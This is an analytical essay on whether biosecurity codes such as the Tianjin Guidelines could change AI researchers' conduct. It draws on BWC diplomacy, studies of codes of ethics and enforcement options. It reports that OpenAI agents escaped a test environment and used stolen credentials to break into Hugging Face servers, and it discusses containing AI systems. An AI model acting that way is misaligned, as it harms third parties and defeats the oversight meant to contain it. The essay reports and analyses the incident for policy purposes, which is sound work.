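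Meyer opened the meeting by pointing to reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. Three days later, at a side event listed by UNODA, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory briefed delegates on what current systems can do in biology. The programme included a discussion of how governments and the BWC might respond. The companies that a code would affect therefore already have some contact with the diplomats.

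The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. The members had still not adopted it, so the Guidelines had no formal standing under the treaty. Bencini had warned in August that the whole process risked "imploding" without an agreement. In a video message on the session's opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and other advances were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

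The sentence on the Guidelines is a minor issue compared with verification or sanctions. The United States could therefore accept it and give up almost nothing, but China could just as easily drop it in exchange for something it wants more.

### Using the Guidelines without the treaty

As Wang and colleagues present it, the drafters' invitation to use the text doesn't depend on a vote in Geneva, so institutions don't have to wait for one. A university could already put the ten principles into its staff handbook, which would bind its employees more firmly than any version of paragraph 9 could.

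Treaty endorsement would mainly help promote the Guidelines. A ministry that has never heard of them might take them more seriously if its own diplomats had agreed to them. This benefit has been slow to arrive, whereas the protein designers had a signed statement the year after their summit, without going through a treaty. It was easier for them because they were a small group with a common specialty, but people who build biological AI models are in a similar position.

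The two research centres have also kept working together despite the dispute between governments. INHR's recommendations, released in Geneva four days after the American objection of December 2025, carried both centres' names. On 18 August 2026, the day after the United States proposed the deletion, Weiwen Zhang and Tom Inglesby spoke at the same side event on the risks of organisms built from mirror-image molecules. UNODA also lists Gjorgjinski, who had suggested putting "Tianjin" in the title, as a speaker.

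There is little documentation of universities, companies or governments rewriting a code or regulation around the Guidelines' ten principles. Praise for the Guidelines is much easier to find, but an academy can endorse them without any laboratory changing its rules.

That doesn't show that nobody uses the guidelines, because no one has to report borrowing from them and no organisation keeps count. A biosafety officer may have copied principle 5 into a training manual without telling anyone. Better evidence of their use would be a funder that makes the principles a condition of its grants, or an employer that has disciplined someone under a code based on them.

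## Would a code borrowed from biosecurity change what AI researchers do?

A code borrowed from biosecurity would probably change little on its own. Codes seem to affect behaviour mainly when an organisation enforces them, and few organisations in biology do. The analogy between the two fields is still better than this weak enforcement suggests, at least for AI work that involves biology.

### The case for the analogy

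Biologists and AI researchers both produce knowledge that other people can put to harmful use, and the person doing the work is often the first who could notice. An engineer reading a model's test results before release is in much the same position as the researchers in the mousepox case. Swiss life scientists made this argument themselves in discussions that their national academy organised. According to Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, they felt strongly that researchers should deal with misuse themselves, because judging the risk takes expert knowledge. (They also had an interest in thinking so, since the alternative was regulation by somebody else.)

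A code is also quicker to write than a law. Xue and colleagues describe legislation as slow and likely to meet resistance, whereas a profession can adjust a voluntary norm as its technology changes. The academies endorsed the final Tianjin text about six months after work on it began, although China had brought its first draft to Geneva six years earlier.

A code can be adopted faster than a law, but it can also delay one. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warns that when companies commit themselves to ethical principles, they give policymakers a reason not to regulate. Supporters of a code can still push for regulation, as Cicero and Inglesby did when they signed the protein designers' commitments as supporters and then argued publicly for mandatory evaluations.

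The last argument is that a code accepted by both China and the United States would be more useful than one written by either country alone, because a developer who takes precautions that a foreign rival skips may lose ground. American and Chinese institutions wrote the Tianjin Guidelines together, but they were research centres with no competing products to delay. Their governments have since failed to agree on which verb to use when referring to the guidelines. The precedent shows that experts from the two countries can agree on principles, which is much easier than getting rival companies to act on them.

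### Where AI differs from biology

A biologist who ignores a code is still subject to the law. The BWC bans biological weapons, and AI has no equivalent ban for a code to build on. Countries also have their own legislation on biological weapons, and institutions oversee laboratory work. Israel, for example, created a national committee in 2008 to assess the risks of proposed experiments on disease agents. Xue and colleagues write that courts have sometimes used widely accepted codes to establish legal standards, so a voluntary code can later acquire legal weight.

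A narrow code on AI and biological weapons would have legal backing from the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons however someone designs them. A broad code covering all advanced AI would have weaker backing, since much of what it warned against wouldn't be illegal under any treaty. AI also lacks routine oversight of legitimate work that could help someone make a weapon. Biology has such oversight, but with gaps. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a review of official recommendations, found no explicit requirement for bioethics training in the American rules on the most dangerous pathogens.

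Most biologists work in universities and government, while competing companies build the most capable AI models. Mittelstadt describes developers under constant pressure to cut costs and raise profits, in firms whose main legal duties are to shareholders. INHR had this problem in mind when it suggested that governments consider mandates.

Academic biologists are under pressure too. For *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed 127 researchers at an American university. Only seven thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider the risks of their work, and most thought these pressures discouraged it. Companies also have some advantages in enforcing a code, because they can write a rule into every employment contract and check their own computers to see whether people follow it. A university would probably find that much harder with its professors.

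The drawback is that the company also chooses the rules.

Nobody can recall model weights after they are published. Biologists have long had to make the same irreversible decision about virus sequences and laboratory methods. But a voluntary code can't stop a developer who disagrees with it, and if one developer publishes a model comparable to those the others withhold, their restraint achieves little.

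The survey by Greene and colleagues suggests that a code should apply from early in a project. Scientists rated dealing with the risks of releasing information as less burdensome while designing a project (2.39 on a five-point scale) than while writing it up (3.29). If AI developers are similar, a code that first applies at release will meet the most resistance, after the team has paid for the training.

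The analogy is weakest where the harm comes from an AI system's own behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had got out of their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents did this to get information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). A rule about guarding against malicious people would hardly cover such an incident.

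Biosafety is a closer parallel, but the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines mention it only in a closing note. AI researchers could borrow its habits of containment and accident reporting, but they would have to redesign the containment because an AI system, unlike a virus in a freezer, could use stolen passwords to escape. A narrow code about biological misuse can leave out this risk, but it is one of the main dangers that a code for advanced AI in general would need to cover.

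### Mittelstadt's four reasons

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave four reasons to expect such principles to work less well in AI than in medicine. Several of these reasons also apply to biology, so they are a problem for the Tianjin model too.

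Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a formal obligation to put the patient's interests first. Neither AI developers nor research biologists have patients, although many biologists work for public institutions, where the conflict with profit is usually milder.

Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and has revised its standards after its worst failures, as it did with the Nuremberg Code of 1947 after the Nazis' experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable history. Biology is between the two. It shares some of medicine's research ethics, and a treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975, but the Swiss scientists thought that few colleagues were aware of the risk of misuse unless they worked in synthetic biology or on dangerous pathogens.

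Mittelstadt's third reason is that medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice. Ethics committees, accreditation and precedents settle most cases, so doctors rarely have to reason from a principle. AI had no proven equivalent when he wrote. Biologists have well-established procedures for preventing accidents but fewer for preventing misuse. One procedure for preventing misuse is the Dual-Use Quickscan, a checklist from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office that helps scientists decide quickly whether a project needs a closer look. An AI version would be fairly easy to write and more useful in daily work than a list of ten principles.

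A doctor who behaves badly can lose their licence to practise. The Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest professional bodies in computing, can expel members, but they can carry on working as before. Biologists generally don't need a licence to do research either, though an institution can bar them from its laboratories.

Mittelstadt complains that principles such as fairness are so vague that people can agree on the word while wanting opposite things. This part of the argument has less force for biosecurity, because hardly anyone disputes that helping to build a biological weapon is wrong. But the vagueness returns when a researcher has to weigh the benefits of publishing against the harms, as Tianjin's principle 7 requires.

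### Do codes change behaviour?

The most direct evidence about software developers comes from *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer, then chose what to do in 11 short scenarios on topics such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. Most of the scenarios were based on dilemmas that developers had posted online.

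McNamara and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups. One read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The other read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, among students or professionals. Excluding the few students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

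This is decent evidence that showing developers a code does little, but it's weaker evidence about codes in general. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code added to a general appeal. Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. When the choice was between taking company data home and staying late at work, 32 of the 34 students who hadn't seen the code chose to stay late. With roughly 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. And it measured what people said they would do after a few minutes' reading, which is very different from working for years under a code that an employer enforces.

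One scenario in the study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only during official tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were more likely to be willing. The study didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, so those who knew about it may simply have been more interested in ethics. Still, teaching AI researchers about Evo's retraining or the drug-discovery company's surprise at its own software seems at least as promising as giving them a list of principles.

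Research outside computing is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt describes a meta-analysis in which codes had a discernible effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations had made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. Hadley's *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) gives AI ethics statements a low priority, citing the ACM experiment. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of a biosecurity code on AI researchers.

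Biologists have had longer to study whether codes work, but Xue and colleagues, who support codes, concede that hardly any empirical work links them to better behaviour by scientists. Greene and colleagues didn't test a code, but their early 2022 survey shows what a code would have to change. They asked scientists how often a typical colleague should consider a given risk, and how often the respondents considered it themselves. Of 31 people who answered about deliberate misuse, only two met their own standard. Yet 82 per cent of those asked agreed at least slightly that considering this risk was their responsibility, even if unofficially.

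So most of these scientists already held the beliefs a code would promote, but few had been trained to deal with deliberate misuse. Only 13 per cent had ever had any training on it, compared with 70 per cent on accidents. The samples were small and came from one university, but people who ignored the invitation were probably less interested in the subject than those who replied.

The Swiss academy hoped to write a code but produced a brochure instead. Most of the 46 scientists in its discussions questioned whether a code would be useful, and many doubted that anyone could enforce it. Some disliked the negative tone of existing codes. Others wanted more specific rules, but admitted these would be hard to write for all life scientists. The participants preferred education and open discussion.

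Education may be the better approach, but nobody has shown that it works either. In *Biosecurity Education in Support of the Tianjin Guidelines*, Shang and Dando estimate that there had been at most about 100 biosecurity education projects since the turn of the century, and they obtained replies from 26. In *Are there sufficient education resources to underpin effective implementation* (2022), a talk on the same survey, they concluded that researchers had rarely evaluated the content and methods adequately or repeated them in other projects. Shang, in *From Essential of Biological Security towards an International Security Education Network*, later called the lasting impact of such work difficult to assess. The courses may have worked, but without measured effects, nobody can promise AI researchers a proven method from biology.

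A small example from amateur biology suggests that a code can matter even when it is poorly known and weakly enforced. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an online community called JOGL had a board write biosafety guidelines for its projects. In interviews for *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, some of the group's leaders and board members doubted that participants knew the guidelines existed, and one board member saw no follow-up on whether anyone obeyed them. But the guidelines apparently helped the organisers, who had the power to refuse projects, to exclude some of them.

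### The OpenAI dismissals

A professional code is most likely to bring researchers into conflict with their employers when it requires them to raise concerns. The Tianjin drafters left out an explicit duty to do so, and Oeschger and Jenal list such a duty among the more contested elements of biosecurity codes. A recent case at OpenAI shows why the details of such a duty matter.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further detail.

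The three researchers give a different account. Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, the independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, Chan reports.

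The public accounts don't settle who is right. The researchers may have shared something they shouldn't have, and the company may also have used a confidentiality rule against people it found inconvenient.

A sentence in a code telling researchers to raise concerns probably wouldn't have helped, because both sides could claim to respect it. OpenAI says it didn't punish anyone for speaking out, and the disagreement is over how the three handled information. A useful code would have had to specify which outside bodies researchers may talk to, what researchers may share, and who decides when the employer objects. If OpenAI had agreed to such terms in advance, Korbak could have pointed to them, or the company could have shown which one Korbak broke. Without that agreement, OpenAI could enforce its own policy by dismissing people, while a professional code would have had no comparable means of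 enforcement.

In the Volkswagen case, engineers did raise objections with their managers, but they didn't take their concerns to the authorities. A duty to report concerns only to managers wouldn't have changed much.

### Who could give a code force?

Employers are the obvious choice to enforce a code because they can train, reward and dismiss staff. After the Swiss discussions ended, the Spiez Laboratory, a federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, issued a code on dual-use research for its staff. An AI company could do the same. But an employer is badly placed to enforce a code against itself, so Mittelstadt wants AI ethics to cover organisations as well as the individuals they employ.

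Xue and colleagues argue that scientific publishers should have biosecurity risks evaluated during peer review. In AI, much of that responsibility would fall to conferences, which could refuse a paper whose authors hadn't assessed a biological model for misuse. This would influence academics and company researchers who care about publishing, but a developer can post model weights online without submitting a paper.

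Funders have a similar reach. The US National Institutes of Health already requires the graduate programmes it funds to teach responsible conduct of research. Biosecurity isn't among the required topics, according to *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula*, so adding it would be a fairly small change. Some of the Swiss scientists suggested giving extra funding to researchers who examine the biosecurity risks of their own projects. Either measure could affect the university team with the virus model, but would have little influence on a company that pays for its own research.

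Legislators can bind companies and individuals whether or not they want to take part. Hadley expects audits before deployment and legal accountability afterwards to have the most impact, but also to face the highest barriers. Mittelstadt proposes licensing developers of high-risk systems, which would give a professional body a license it could revoke. The precedent from software engineering is discouraging. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, despite the ACM's opposition to licensing, and a national examination introduced in 2013 ended six years later after only 81 people had taken it.

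Legislators can also specify whom people may tell about a danger and protect those who report it. A court could then examine why an employer dismissed someone, and could see evidence that the public doesn't have in the OpenAI case.
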